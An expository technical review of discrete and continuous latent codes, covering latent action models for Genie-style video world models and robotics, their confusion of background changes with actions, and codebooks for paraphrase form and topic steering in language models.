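| Skilled play | Random play | 25.47 | 32.09 |
| Skilled play | Skilled play | 31.97 | 34.44 |

True actions gave better predictions every time. The difference in the first row corresponds to a squared error about six times as large with learned codes. The gap was much smaller with skilled play in both training and testing, perhaps because a skilled player's movements are more regular and so easier to encode. Savov and colleagues attribute the gap to uncertainty in the latent action model. The scores don't show whether the codes were inconsistent or just left out details.

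The quality of the codes also depended on how the team trained the model. To compare GenieRedux with Jafar, another open version of Genie, they trained the latent action model separately from the dynamics model, as Jafar does. GenieRedux's actions became much worse, and it tended to keep the character still when told to act. It isn't obvious why, because in the original Genie the dynamics model's errors are never used to adjust the codes, even though the two models train at the same time.

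Codes for pictures and codes for changes are less distinct than Genie's design suggests. Savov and colleagues found that one of the 1,024 picture codes in their tokenizer had come to mean "this area has not changed", though they had not designed it to. The code is easy to name but not useful as a game control.

Genie's training data makes consistency easier to achieve because most platform games let the character run left and right and jump, so the same few codes can cover all of them. Savov and colleagues collected 483 platform games and had to label the controls by hand, because each game assigns its buttons differently. A latent action model avoids this problem because it infers actions from movement in the video, not from button presses. But "jump" has no obvious equivalent in a driving game or a puzzle, and Bruce and colleagues trained a separate model for robots. They didn't test whether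 one set of eight codes could keep the same meanings across such different kinds of video.

### Keys and words in the later Genie models

The first Genie was too slow for ordinary play because it took about a second to generate each frame, which represents a tenth of a second of game time. It could also use only the last 16 frames as context. Its successors are much faster, and people control them differently.

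Genie 2 generates 3D worlds that people explore with a keyboard and mouse. In *Genie 2* (2024), Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues explain that W moves the character forward, S backward, and A and D left and right, while the space bar makes it jump. The player therefore knows what each control should do before pressing it. Parker-Holder and colleagues don't explain how the model learned to connect keys with movements. They could have trained it on recorded key presses, or they could have matched keys to learned codes, much as they did for CoinRun.

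Familiar keys don't guarantee precise control. In one of the team's outtakes, a ghost appears in a garden while the player is doing nothing.

In Genie 3, users still move around with navigation controls, but they can now also type instructions to change the weather or introduce a new character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, call these instructions "promptable world events". They list the limited range of actions as a weakness, because the character doesn't necessarily carry out the typed events itself. If a user asks for rain, for example, the character doesn't cause it.

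Google released Genie 4 to some subscribers in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, a user starts with a text description or an image, then types short instructions to change events, camera angles and sound while exploring. Google's Gemini models help interpret the instructions. In an early robotics experiment, a Gemini model breaks a task into steps and passes them to Genie 4 as text captions. The first Genie's robot model instead used numbered codes, which someone had to try out before labelling them "down", "up" and "left".

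Google DeepMind doesn't mention a learned action codebook in its descriptions of Genie 2, 3 or 4. They might still use one internally, but users no longer choose from a list of unnamed codes. Written instructions also allow far more than eight kinds of change, though a model could still respond to "jump" differently in different worlds. Google DeepMind warns that details in Genie 4's worlds can drift, especially after several complex instructions, but gives no figures for how reliably the model follows instructions.

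## When video codes record background changes instead of actions

Genie learned from platform games, where most changes on the screen come from the player. In ordinary video, leaves move, cameras shake and strangers walk past. These changes between frames are exogenous, meaning that the agent's action did not cause them. The training loss does not distinguish them from the agent's own movements.

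Suppose a character steps left in a frame of 160 by 90 pixels, changing 100 pixels by 1 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. At the same moment, a cloud dims all 14,400 pixels by 0.1. If the decoder misses the step, this adds 100 × 1² = 100 to the total squared error, while missing the cloud adds 14,400 × 0.1² = 144. If the code has room for only one, encoding the cloud lowers the loss more.

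### Two codes for four outcomes

The same thing happens in a simpler scene with only one point. The agent's action moves the point 1 unit left or right, and the background moves it 2 units up or down. All four combinations are equally likely, and the codebook has two codes.

If the codes separate up from down, they lie at (0, 2) and (0, −2). The decoder gets the vertical movement right but misses the horizontal movement by 1 unit, so the squared error is 1. If the codes separate left from right, they lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the decoder misses the vertical movement by 2 units, for a squared error of 4. The best two codes therefore describe the background. If the background moves the point by only 0.5 units, the best two codes describe the action instead, because they leave a squared error of 0.25 while codes for the background still leave 1.

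The background codes fail only as a way to control the agent. They would do well on most other tests of an edit code because each has the same effect every time, the two are clearly different, and anyone could name them "up" and "down".

A codebook with four codes would reduce the error to zero, but "left" would have two codes, one for each movement of the background. Each further background change with two directions would double the number of codes needed, and no code would represent "left" independently of the background.

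### Latent actions as principal components

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out when this happens in a simplified model built from linear maps. A frame is a list of numbers o, and the next frame is

$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon, \qquad q = Xa.$$

Here a is the agent's action, the matrix X turns it into a visible effect q, and ε is the exogenous change. The encoder computes a latent z from both frames, and the decoder predicts the next frame from the current one and z:

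$$z = Co + Do', \qquad \hat{o}' = Ao + Bz.$$

Training chooses the matrices A, B, C and D to minimise the squared error. Substituting the first equation into the others gives

$$\hat{o}' - o' = (A + BC + BD - I)\,o + (BD - I)(q + \varepsilon).$$

The first part of this error depends on the current frame, and the second depends on the change. If the frame and the change are uncorrelated, the two squared errors simply add up. Training can then remove the first part by choosing A, which leaves

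$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|(BD - I)(q + \varepsilon)\|^2.$$

The loss would be zero if BD were the identity matrix. But z has far fewer numbers than a frame, so BD can preserve the change along only a few directions. The loss is smallest when BD keeps the directions along which q + ε varies most, as PCA does. The remaining loss is the variance along all the other directions.

The moving point has a variance of 1 horizontally and 4 vertically. A one-number latent would keep the vertical direction and leave an error of 1, the same as the best pair of codes.

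When the action causes all the change in a video, a latent with at least as many dimensions as the action captures the action completely, even though the model never sees an action label. Random sensor noise does little harm, because it adds the same variance in every direction and so doesn't change how the directions rank by variance.

Movement by other agents is harder to deal with. Zhang and colleagues simulated actions and background changes with eight dimensions each. The latent captured the action first when the background changes had half the standard deviation of the action's effects, but captured the background first when they had twice the standard deviation. In the second case, no latent size kept the background out, though a larger latent could hold the action as well.

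The analysis assumes that the change is uncorrelated with the current frame, which is rarely true of skilled play. If an expert always jumps at the edge of a cliff, the decoder can predict the jump from the picture, even if the latent doesn't encode it. In the simulations, latents held less information about the actions when the actions were more predictable. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on more random behaviour. This predictability may also explain why GenieRedux lost so little accuracy on skilled play when it used learned codes.

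*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that a more basic ambiguity remains even with unlimited video of one player. Suppose that, after a certain frame, a character goes left half the time and right half the time. The player might be pressing two reliable buttons equally often, one for left and one for right. The videos would look the same if the buttons were unreliable, with one leading left three-quarters of the time and the other only a quarter of the time.

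Comparing players who favour different actions can help separate actions from background changes. Under suitable conditions, it identifies the actions in each situation, though their numbering may differ between situations. Edit codes are consistent only if each action has the same number everywhere, which requires further assumptions, including continuity between situations.

### Removing the scene and adding action labels

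Even when only the action changes the frame, a latent can contain information unrelated to the action. In the linear model, the encoder can add a copy of the current frame to z and the decoder can subtract it without affecting the loss.

Zhang and colleagues show that data augmentation prevents this. They shift both of the encoder's frames by the same random amount and shift the decoder's frame by a different amount, so the decoder can no longer cancel the copy. Training then leads to A = I and C = −D, which gives

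$$z = D(o' - o) = D(q + \varepsilon).$$

With augmentation, the latent depends only on the difference between the frames, much as in models that subtract one embedding from another, so "no change" has the same latent in every scene. But the formula still includes ε, which represents background movement, so augmentation removes the background's appearance from the latent but not its movement.

To reduce the effect of ε, the researchers also trained the model to predict the action from z for the few pairs of frames with known actions. In the simulations, labels for 1% of the data were enough to make the latent encode the action despite a strong background. The supporting proof covers only the case where actions and background act in perpendicular directions and the labelled data has unlimited weight.

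Zhang and colleagues leave quantised codes to future work. The moving-point example shows that a codebook can capture the same changes as PCA, but not that it always will.

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) studied the problem with neural networks. They used videos of four simulated tasks, such as a cheetah running and a humanoid walking, and added moving backgrounds, camera shake and changes in the body's colour. They started from LAPO, an earlier latent action model by Schmidt and Jiang that uses a codebook. They measured the quality of its latents with a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict the true action from the latent.

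LAPO's latents were poor when the videos contained distractors. On clean videos, removing the codebook greatly improved the latents. Codebook collapse doesn't fully explain this, because a newer form of quantisation that avoids collapse was little better. The actions in these tasks are continuous, so a short list of codes may fit them badly. Nikulin and colleagues also suspect that when a latent can hold little information, the encoder may use that capacity for background changes, and they advise against quantisation for real-world video.

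Their own model, LAOM, expands the latent from 128 numbers to 8,192 so that it can hold both the action and the background. Together with other changes, such as comparing frames up to ten steps apart, this improved the probe's results eightfold on videos with distractors. But a probe shows only that the latent contains the action. An agent that learns to imitate these latents has to predict the background too, and LAOM's agents did much worse with distractors than without them.

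Labels for about 2.5% of the data raised the agents' performance 4.2-fold on average, to 44% of what an agent achieved with labels for all the data. Labels also made small latents practical, since shrinking the latent from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without them. But when the model learned from three bodies and then controlled a fourth, it did no better than an agent trained from scratch on the fourth body's labels.

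### Swapping the next frame in LAPA

A latent can also describe what the next frame looks like instead of what changed, a problem called future leakage. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that the linear model can't fully avoid it. The decoder has to rebuild the next frame, including its new background, but only the encoder sees that frame, so any new information about the background must pass through the latent z. If the exogenous change varies in every direction, every latent that minimises the loss depends on the next frame's background.

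Lee and colleagues tested for leakage in LAPA, a model that learns discrete latent actions from video to help train robots. They paired videos of a robot arm with edited copies in which a different, simulated robot makes the same movements. The encoder received the current frame from the original video and the next frame from the edited copy. The decoder received that same current frame and the resulting latent. If the latent described only movement, the decoder should have drawn the original robot in its new position, but its output looked more like the simulated robot.

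The match with the true next frame was 7.3 dB worse than in normal use, or about five times the squared error. The match with the swapped frame was only 1.9 dB worse than when the model processed the edited video from start to finish. The model was also 1.4 dB worse on edited videos in general, so the output was about 4 dB closer to the wrong robot's frame than to the right one's.

The test shows clearly that LAPA's latents can carry a robot's appearance, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do, because one robot never turns into another in a real video. When the encoder receives two frames showing different robots, the change of robot is part of the change between them, so even a model that encoded only changes might include it.

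The analysis also separates exogenous change into how often the background changes and how strongly the model's input responds when it does. A background that moves by 4 units in a quarter of the frame pairs contributes an average squared change of 0.25 × 16 = 4, the same as one that moves by 2 units every time. Researchers can't control how often the background changes in existing videos, but they can reduce the input's response by replacing raw pixels with features from a pretrained image network. With features from DINOv2, a widely used pretrained network, the model attended more to the objects the robot was handling.

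Another remedy requires two recordings of the same movement with different backgrounds. The encoder infers the latent from one recording, and the decoder uses it to rebuild the other. Information about the shared movement helps the decoder do this, but information about the first background is of little use.

Lee and colleagues tested this in a small VQ-VAE, which gives some of the evidence on quantised codes that the linear analysis lacks. A square moved through the top three rows of a 4-by-4 grid while the bottom-row pixels changed at random. As the random pixels became brighter, the ordinary model's codes increasingly described them. Training with paired backgrounds or action labels largely prevented this. The test was unusually hard for the ordinary model because only the bottom row was unpredictable. The square followed a fixed path, so the decoder could predict its next move without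 a code.

Similar remedies do not always help. Bu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*, compared 41 designs by how well robots performed tasks after training with them. The original LAPO approach averaged a 73% success rate across three simulated benchmarks. Adding a constraint based on optical flow, which estimates how each part of the picture moves, reduced this to 69%. Giving the encoder differences in image features instead of the next frame, to prevent leakage, reduced it to 72%. These benchmarks may contain too little background movement for such remedies to help. *Segment to Focus* (2026) instead uses masks that pick out the agent in each frame, and needs no action labels.

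### Uncurated video and the limits of a short list

In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained latent action models on a large collection of YouTube videos without selecting for one kind of agent or scene. They compared three ways to limit the information a latent can carry. Sparse latents keep most of their 128 numbers near zero, noisy latents add random variation as a VAE does, and discrete latents use a codebook.

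With sparse and noisy latents, the researchers could adjust the limit to vary accuracy from nearly that of unrestricted prediction down to that of a model with no latent action. With discrete latents, accuracy stayed close to that of the model with no latent action, whatever their capacity. When a man walked into a room, the sparse and noisy versions reproduced him fairly well, while the discrete version showed something like a blob.

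A single codebook has trouble with such videos because it would need a separate code for every combination of movements. If the picture is divided into nine regions, and the contents of each can move left, move right or stay still, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. A continuous latent could describe them all with nine numbers.

Garrido and colleagues then used a cycle-consistency test to check whether latents inferred from one video work in another. They inferred latents from video A and applied them to video B, then inferred new latents from the result and applied those to A. The table shows the error in predicting video A before and after this round trip on Kinetics, a collection of videos of human activities. The error measures visual difference, so lower is better.

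| Latents | Capacity | Original error | Error after round trip | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Low | 0.32 | 0.33 | 1.03× |
| Discrete | High | 0.27 | 0.29 | 1.07× |
| Sparse | Low | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.20× |
| Sparse | High | 0.19 | 0.24 | 1.30× |
| Noisy | Low | 0.30 | 0.34 | 1.13× |
| Noisy | High | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.34× |

Predictions from discrete latents degrade the least in the round trip, which fits the hope that a small codebook leads to general codes. But discrete latents also contribute less to the predictions, so the round trip can do less damage. A model that ignored its latents would score a perfect 1.00×, because changing them would have no effect. Even after the round trip, the high-capacity sparse latents gave better predictions (0.24) than the discrete ones did before it (0.27).

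The test also can't detect a code that means "left" in video A and "jump" in video B. Applying the code from A to B produces a jump, and the encoder gives that jump the same code. Applied to A again, the code produces a step left, as it did originally.

The best evidence of what these latents encode comes from individual examples. Applying the latents from a man's walk to a video of a flying ball made the ball move left. In a video with two people, only the person nearest the original walker's position in the frame began to walk. The latents therefore seem to encode something like "whatever is here moves left". People can name this kind of edit, but it is relative to the camera, not to a particular agent.

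The same robot arm movement looks different from different camera positions. Garrido and colleagues trained a small network to translate known robot actions into latents. When given only the action, the network learned to output a latent that produced no movement. It also needed earlier frames to output the right latent. With those frames, even discrete latents gave good predictions for a robot arm and for a moving vehicle's camera.

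Discrete codes work best when a few kinds of movement cover most of the video. A short list of codes makes each one easier to reuse but leaves out rare or detailed changes. Adding capacity recovers some of these changes, but the codes then also capture more information specific to the original scene.

### Why the leakage tests disagree

Garrido and colleagues also tested for future leakage. They joined unrelated videos to create sudden scene cuts and measured how much the prediction error rose. If a latent contained the whole next frame, the decoder could predict the new scene as easily as any other. Instead, the error rose to between 2.0 and 2.5 times its normal level for every type of latent. They conclude that leakage is not a practical problem in their models, but Lee and colleagues found a clear case of it in LAPA.

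Much of the difference comes from what each test counts as leakage. The scene-cut test measures whether the latent can carry an entire unfamiliar picture, while the robot-swap test measures whether it can carry part of one in a scene that otherwise stays the same. A latent might have enough capacity to encode the colour and shape of a robot arm but not a whole new room. Even in the scene-cut test, latents with more capacity let the decoder reconstruct more of the new scene, although very poorly.

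LAPA learns by predicting pixels, whereas Garrido and colleagues predict features from a pretrained video network, which leave out some visual detail. They suggest that the variety of their videos and the way the latent enters their model also make copying harder to learn. They add that a model that fails to copy a scene cut cannot be copying frames perfectly, but one that succeeds might still not copy frames in ordinary video. The same caution applies to the robot swap.

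### CLAW and other recent comparisons

*CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that uses the true actions to check whether a latent has the same effect in different scenes. The test groups frame changes that share an action, such as "move left", then infers a latent from one scene and applies it in another where the same action occurred. The leakage score compares the resulting prediction error with the error when the latent is inferred from the second scene itself. A score of 0 means that the latent works equally well in both scenes, while a latent that contains only the first scene's next frame scores 1. Unlike the round-trip test, this test can detect a code whose meaning changes between scenes.

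The table combines this score with Δ_t PSNR, Genie's measure of how much the latents affect the output. LAPO uses discrete codes, and the other three models use continuous latents.

| Game | Measure | LAPO | AdaWorld | CoMo | CLAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | Δ_t PSNR | 9.14 | 0.15 | 7.43 | 8.31 |
| Crafter | Leakage | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Climber | Δ_t PSNR | 4.90 | 1.86 | 5.59 | 5.83 |
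| Climber | Leakage | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Ninja | Δ_t PSNR | 5.27 | 2.56 | 7.32 | 9.02 |
| Ninja | Leakage | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

AdaWorld's low leakage on Crafter is misleading, because its latents have almost no effect on the output. CoMo's latents have a strong effect but often fail to transfer. LAPO's scores show that a codebook doesn't guarantee consistency, even in fairly simple games. CLAW has the best balance on Ninja, but its score of 0.51 on Climber still indicates heavy dependence on the original scene.

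CLAW reduces leakage by also having the decoder predict the next frame from the latent without the current frame. If this prediction is good, the latent contains the next frame's appearance, so training pushes the encoder to make the prediction worse. When Ayalew and colleagues used the models to plan actions in four games, CLAW succeeded about 62% of the time on average and LAPO about 52%. The models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to continuous latents alone.

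Ayalew and colleagues also point out a limit of comparing codes with true actions. In Crafter, a player who walks into a wall has pressed a movement key, but the picture barely changes. A latent action model is given only the images, so it may reasonably encode the key press as "no movement". Some mismatches between codes and key presses are therefore not errors in the codes.

Results from robotics are more favourable to discrete codes. In the comparison by Bu and colleagues, the type of limit on the latent made little difference on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, which changed the robot's starting conditions, a VQ-VAE achieved a 52% success rate, compared with 43% to 47% for the continuous versions. In *From Pixels to Tokens*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training a robot's vision-language model to predict discrete latent actions directly worked better than the other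 strategies they tested. These results show that discrete codes can be useful training targets, but a code can help a robot without having a meaning that a person could name.

Some newer models try to avoid a fixed choice between short and detailed codes. *FlexLAM* (Yoshimoto, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes each change with a sequence of discrete codes and randomly cuts off the end of the sequence during training. Earlier codes therefore have to be useful on their own, while later ones can add detail. In a simulated 3D environment with action labels for only 0.025% of the data, a single FlexLAM model beat models trained separately with fixed lengths of 4, 16 and 64 codes. When the labels came from a single task, the fixed 64-code model did worse than random play on one of the other tasks. FlexLAM's first codes might come closest to edit types, but Yoshimoto and colleagues did not ask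 people to name them.

Continuous latents can also have parts with a fairly clear meaning. *OneLA* (2026) builds each change from 32 learned orthogonal directions, with a number for each direction. On game videos, a classifier that used only one of these numbers for each action scored 65 out of 100, compared with 67 when it used all 32. Over 40 round trips between scenes, OneLA's error in camera rotation was 25% lower than the next best model's, although none of the models in that test used a codebook. Small networks translate ordinary controls, such as keyboard commands, into latent actions, so users don't have to adjust the numbers themselves. Training these networks requires some video with recorded commands.

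## Codes for the form and content of sentences

People often ask the same question in different words, so paraphrases are easy to find, unlike pairs of videos that show the same movement against different backgrounds. Two models from the University of Edinburgh learn from such questions. They use codes for a sentence's phrasing and a separate continuous vector for its meaning, so changing the codes should produce a paraphrase.

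### Three questions for each training example

*Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing* (Hosking and Lapata, 2021) introduced the first model, Separator, which describes the form of a question with four codes, each from its own codebook of 256. Hosking and Lapata reasoned that questions have far fewer forms than meanings. Any one property of form has only a few variants, and four codes still allow 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations.

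To separate form from meaning, each training example contains three questions. If the target is "How heavy is a moose?", the model might receive these two inputs:

- "How much do moose weigh?" has the same meaning but a different form. It supplies the continuous vector.
- "How much is a surgeon's income?" has the same form but a different meaning. It supplies the four codes.

The decoder has to produce the target from the vector and the codes alone. It has to get the meaning from the vector, because the surgeon question contains nothing about moose, and the form from the codes, because the other question has the wrong form.

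The paraphrases came from the question-and-answer sites WikiAnswers and Quora. An automatic tool labelled each question's form by dividing the question into phrases and replacing them with their types. For example, "How heavy is a moose?" becomes "How [adverb phrase] is a [noun phrase]?" Questions with the same template count as having the same form, so the codes learn form as this tool defines it.

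For a new question, a small network predicts suitable codes, so the user doesn't need to choose them. The codes describe the form of the output, not the change from the input. For example, a code for "how" questions would change a "what" question but might leave a "how" question as it was.

### How well form and meaning separate

Hosking and Lapata tested whether the model separates meaning from form by finding, for each question, the one with the most similar encoding. When they compared meaning vectors, the nearest question was a paraphrase 94% of the time and shared the template 5% of the time. When they compared form codes, the figures were 7% and 87%. An ordinary VAE trained on paraphrases stored meaning in both parts. These results are strong evidence that the four codes together represent form, at least as the automatic tool defines it.

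They scored the paraphrases with iBLEU, which rewards similarity to people's paraphrases and penalises copying the input:

$$\text{iBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU}(\text{output}, \text{references}) - (1-\alpha)\,\text{BLEU}(\text{output}, \text{input}).$$

With α = 0.7, Separator scored 14.8 on the WikiAnswers questions and 5.8 on the Quora questions, compared with 13.7 and 3.4 for the best of the other systems. The scores rose to 30.0 and 12.3 when the codes came from a question with the same template as a reference paraphrase. This is also evidence of consistency, because that question had a different meaning and its codes could still give another question the intended form. But the test changes all four codes together, so it provides little evidence about any one of them.

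Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared paraphrases of 200 questions from four systems. The VAE kept the meaning best but changed the wording least. Separator changed the wording most, and did better than the other two systems on both meaning and fluency. But it doesn't always preserve the question. In one published example, it turns "What is the most known singer?" into "Who is the most famous singer in America?"

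Hosking and Lapata tested what each codebook represents by measuring how well its codes predict properties of a question. They used entropy, which is lower when a code predicts a property better. If 90% of the questions with a certain code begin with "what" and 10% with "how", the entropy of the question word is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The second codebook was the best predictor of the question word and its position, and the third was the best predictor of the type of prepositional phrase. No single codebook determined the length.

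Hosking and Lapata describe the second codebook as controlling the question's structure, but this analysis shows only how the encoder sorts existing questions. They didn't swap one code and check the output. English has far fewer question words than the codebook has codes, so many codes probably share a question word. Hosking and Lapata acknowledge that learning interpretable codes needs further work.

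### Residual quantisation

*Hierarchical Sketch Induction for Paraphrase Generation* (Hosking, Tang and Lapata, 2022) replaced the four separate codes with three that run from coarse to fine. Its model, HRQ-VAE, has 16 codes at each level, which gives 16³ = 4,096 combinations, called sketches.

The method is residual quantisation. The model encodes a vector roughly with one code, then encodes the remaining error with a code from the next level. If r₁ is the encoder's output and each level d has its own codebook, the nearest code and the new remainder are

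$$q_d = \arg\min_j \|r_d - e^{(d)}_j\|, \qquad r_{d+1} = r_d - e^{(d)}_{q_d}.$$

The decoder receives the sum of the three chosen codes. (During training, the model samples each code at random, favouring the nearer ones.)

Suppose the encoder's output is (2.7, 1.2) and the nearest first-level code is (3, 0). The remainder is (−0.3, 1.2). If the nearest second-level code is (0, 1), the remainder becomes (−0.3, 0.2). A third-level code at (−0.4, 0) leaves (0.1, 0.2). The decoder receives the sum of the three codes, (2.6, 1).

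Two additions encourage the first code to hold the most general information. The codes at each level start half as long as those in the level above, and training cuts the sketch short at random, with probability 0.3 at each level. According to the formula, the decoder receives all three codes 34% of the time, the first two 15%, only the first 21% and none 30%, so the first code has to be useful by itself. FlexLAM later used a similar method for video.

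Removing the third code at test time lowered iBLEU by 2.5 points, and removing the second as well lowered it by 5.5, so each level contributes something. Hosking and colleagues also tested a model with a single list of 48 codes, which scored 3 to 13 points lower. One choice from 48 carries at most 5.6 bits, while three choices from 16 carry up to 12, so the two models do not have equal capacity, although the paper describes them that way because 3 × 16 = 48. The single list may have done worse because it allows fewer forms, not because it lacks an order from coarse to fine.

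### Changing the sketch while keeping the meaning

In the clearest example, the input is "Two types of fat in body?" and the sketch comes from "How many states are in the USA?" Hosking and colleagues kept the meaning vector fixed and added one code at a time.

| Codes used | Output |
|---|---|
| None | What are the different types of fats in the body? |
| First | How many types of fats are there in the body? |
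| First two | How many fats does the body have? |
| All three | How many fat are in the body? |

The output moves steadily towards the form of the question about states. But the first code, by making the input a "how many" question, also changes what it asks for from two types of fat to a number. The question word affects both form and meaning, so a code that controls it can't always preserve the intent.

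Hosking and colleagues also tried 14 sketches on the same meaning. Two of the codes have effects that are easy to name. All the outputs with code 13 at the first level were "what" questions, and all those with code 6 at the third level used "a" before "body". The 14 sketches produced only 11 different questions, one of which was "Types of fats are different from body fat?" The researchers named the codes themselves and warn that interpreting them is difficult. Because every output has the same meaning vector, the example doesn't show whether code 13 produces "what" questions from other inputs.

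Average scores are better evidence that the sketches are useful. These iBLEU scores use α = 0.8, so they are higher than Separator's original scores. The third dataset, MSCOCO, contains captions by several people for each image.

| Model | WikiAnswers | Quora | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 20.5 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Separator | 22.0 | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| HRQ-VAE, predicted sketch | 24.9 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
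| HRQ-VAE, sketch known to be suitable | 34.9 | 33.0 | 26.1 |

On Quora, HRQ-VAE's paraphrases were closer to the references than Separator's, but they also copied more of the input. When crowdworkers compared paraphrases of 300 sentences, the VAE again kept the meaning best and changed the wording least. HRQ-VAE preserved meaning better than Separator and was more fluent. The workers judged whole paraphrases, so their ratings support the model's output but do not show that people would give its codes the same names.

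### One code for every token

HRQ-VAE uses at most 12 bits for the form of a whole sentence. *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) introduces T5VQVAE, which chooses one of 10,000 codes for every token (a word or part of a word). The codes for a nine-token sentence can therefore carry about 120 bits. T5VQVAE is built on T5, a pretrained language model, and has no separate vector for meaning, so its codes represent content and form together.

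T5VQVAE allows very local changes to a sentence. In a test called traversal, the researchers changed the code at one position in "an animal requires warmth in cold environments". Changing the verb's code gave "needs", "wants" or "brings", and changing the last word's code gave "climates" or "systems". The rest of the sentence mostly stayed the same, whereas Optimus, an earlier VAE with one vector for the whole sentence, rewrote nearly everything. But T5VQVAE's edits don't reliably preserve meaning, and one changed "cold environments" to "warm environments".

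Zhang and colleagues also moved gradually from one sentence to another, measuring smoothness as the distance between the two sentences divided by the total length of the path. If the distance is 4 and the steps add up to 8, the smoothness is 0.5. Over 100 pairs, T5VQVAE averaged 0.65 and Optimus 0.22. However, a path that jumps straight to the target would score a perfect 1, so a high score indicates few detours but not necessarily gradual change.

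There is also a problem with the printed rule for choosing the codes along the path. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, it picks the code e_j that minimises

$$(1-t)\,\|e_{\text{previous}} - e_j\| + t\,\|e_{\text{target}} - e_j\|.$$

The best choice is always the previous code before t = 0.5 and always the target code after it, which would make every path a single jump. But the published paths contain intermediate sentences, such as "some species mammals do not have speckled wings", so the experiments probably used a different rule, perhaps with squared distances.

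In a third test, the researchers added the codes of two sentences to combine their content. The results often mix the words without making sense. For example, adding a sentence about rabbits to one about winter gave "december is a kind of animal that may be in a winter".

Each of these codes stands for a token in context, so the codes don't correspond to edit types. To replace a verb with a synonym, a user needs a different code for each verb. To turn a statement into a question, they have to change several codes, and which ones depends on the sentence. The loss also favours having more codes. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of codes from 2,000 to 22,000 in a smaller version, the BLEU score for reconstructing sentences rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

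With so many codes, the network does not have to rely much on general categories. The larger of its two sets of science sentences has 11,430, averaging about nine words each, or about ten words per code, whereas each code in the Edit-VQVAE had to cover thousands of program pairs.

Words don't each have their own code either. As a verb, "is" was assigned 24 different codes and "are" was assigned six. An automatic tool labelled each word's role in the sentence, and in t-SNE plots the points for a word in one role completely overlapped those for the same word in other roles. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as poor separation of roles. The overlap could be an artefact of t-SNE, but the count of 24 codes doesn't depend on the plots.

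### Named types of inference

A person can still use token codes to make a recognisable edit. Given "a shark is a kind of fish" and "a fish is a kind of aquatic animal", Zhang and colleagues replaced the representation of "fish" in the second sentence with that of "shark", and the decoder produced "a shark is a kind of aquatic animal". No single code represents this type of edit, called argument substitution, and the researchers chose which parts to exchange.

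When trained to infer conclusions directly, the model scored 0.46 BLEU, compared with 0.57 for ordinary T5 and at most 0.09 for the earlier VAEs. The codebook therefore reduced quality, but much less than compressing each sentence into a single vector did.

In the doctoral thesis *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, Zhang (2026), T5VQVAE's first author, aims to make "localised, quasi-symbolic" changes to meaning and presents T5VQVAE as a baseline for doing so with discrete codes. Zhang concludes that full control of inference requires systematic annotation of inference rules.

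Zhang therefore defined ten types of inference, including argument substitution and conjunction, using a formal notation for sentence meaning. The annotations cover 84% of 5,134 examples. A T5 model receives the premises and the name of an inference type, and Zhang reports that this makes its conclusions more accurate and improves control. People chose the categories before the model learned to follow them, as with PerfCoder's strategies for faster programs.

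### Codes inside a language model

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) put codebooks inside existing language models. At chosen points in the network, they replaced the vector of internal activations with the sum of the k most similar codes, usually from a list of 10,000. They then continued training the whole model to predict text. They aimed to find codes with a recognisable meaning and switch them on to steer what the model writes.

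They first tested this on number sequences from a simulated machine they had built, so the state labels were exact. The machine moved at random among 100 states, each written as two digits, and a small Transformer learned to predict the next digit. Some codes became active almost only when the machine was in a particular state. On average, these codes were right 97% of the time, compared with 71% for the best single neuron.

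Tamkin and colleagues confirmed that the codes affect the output by replacing the codes for one state with those for another in 500 random cases. The predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. Changing the codes in only one layer had a much smaller effect, as did changing only some of the speech codes in Mimi. In later layers, some codes covered several states that tend to be followed by similar digits.

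The model with these clearer codes, which used one code at a time, was less accurate than the original. It produced valid moves between states only 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the original. With 128 codes at a time, accuracy rose to 96%, but a person would have many more active codes to interpret.

The researchers looked for topic codes in ordinary text. They selected codes active on more than half of the words in a passage, then read other passages where the same codes were active and kept the codes whose passages seemed to share a topic. To steer the model, they activated these codes for every word it generated. Each attention head normally has eight active codes, and they replaced either one or all eight with a topic code. The table shows how often texts from a model trained on Wikipedia articles mentioned the topic.

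| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Film | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Song | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

In a smaller model trained on children's stories, replacing one code per head raised the share of texts that mentioned the target topic to between 65% and 100% across seven topics. These large effects show that the codes work as controls, but the scoring was simple. A text counted as being about video games if it contained the word "game", so a story about a football game would also count. The test didn't measure whether the text made sense, and Tamkin and colleagues say that the steered stories are often incoherent.

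To control each topic, the researchers assembled by hand a group of 4 to 18 codes spread across the model. These codes change the content of the text rather than its form. With the video-game codes, the model continued "The war was fought" with text about a game's release. The model can't rewrite a finished paragraph in a different style while keeping its meaning, and Tamkin and colleagues leave steering of style and sentiment to future work.

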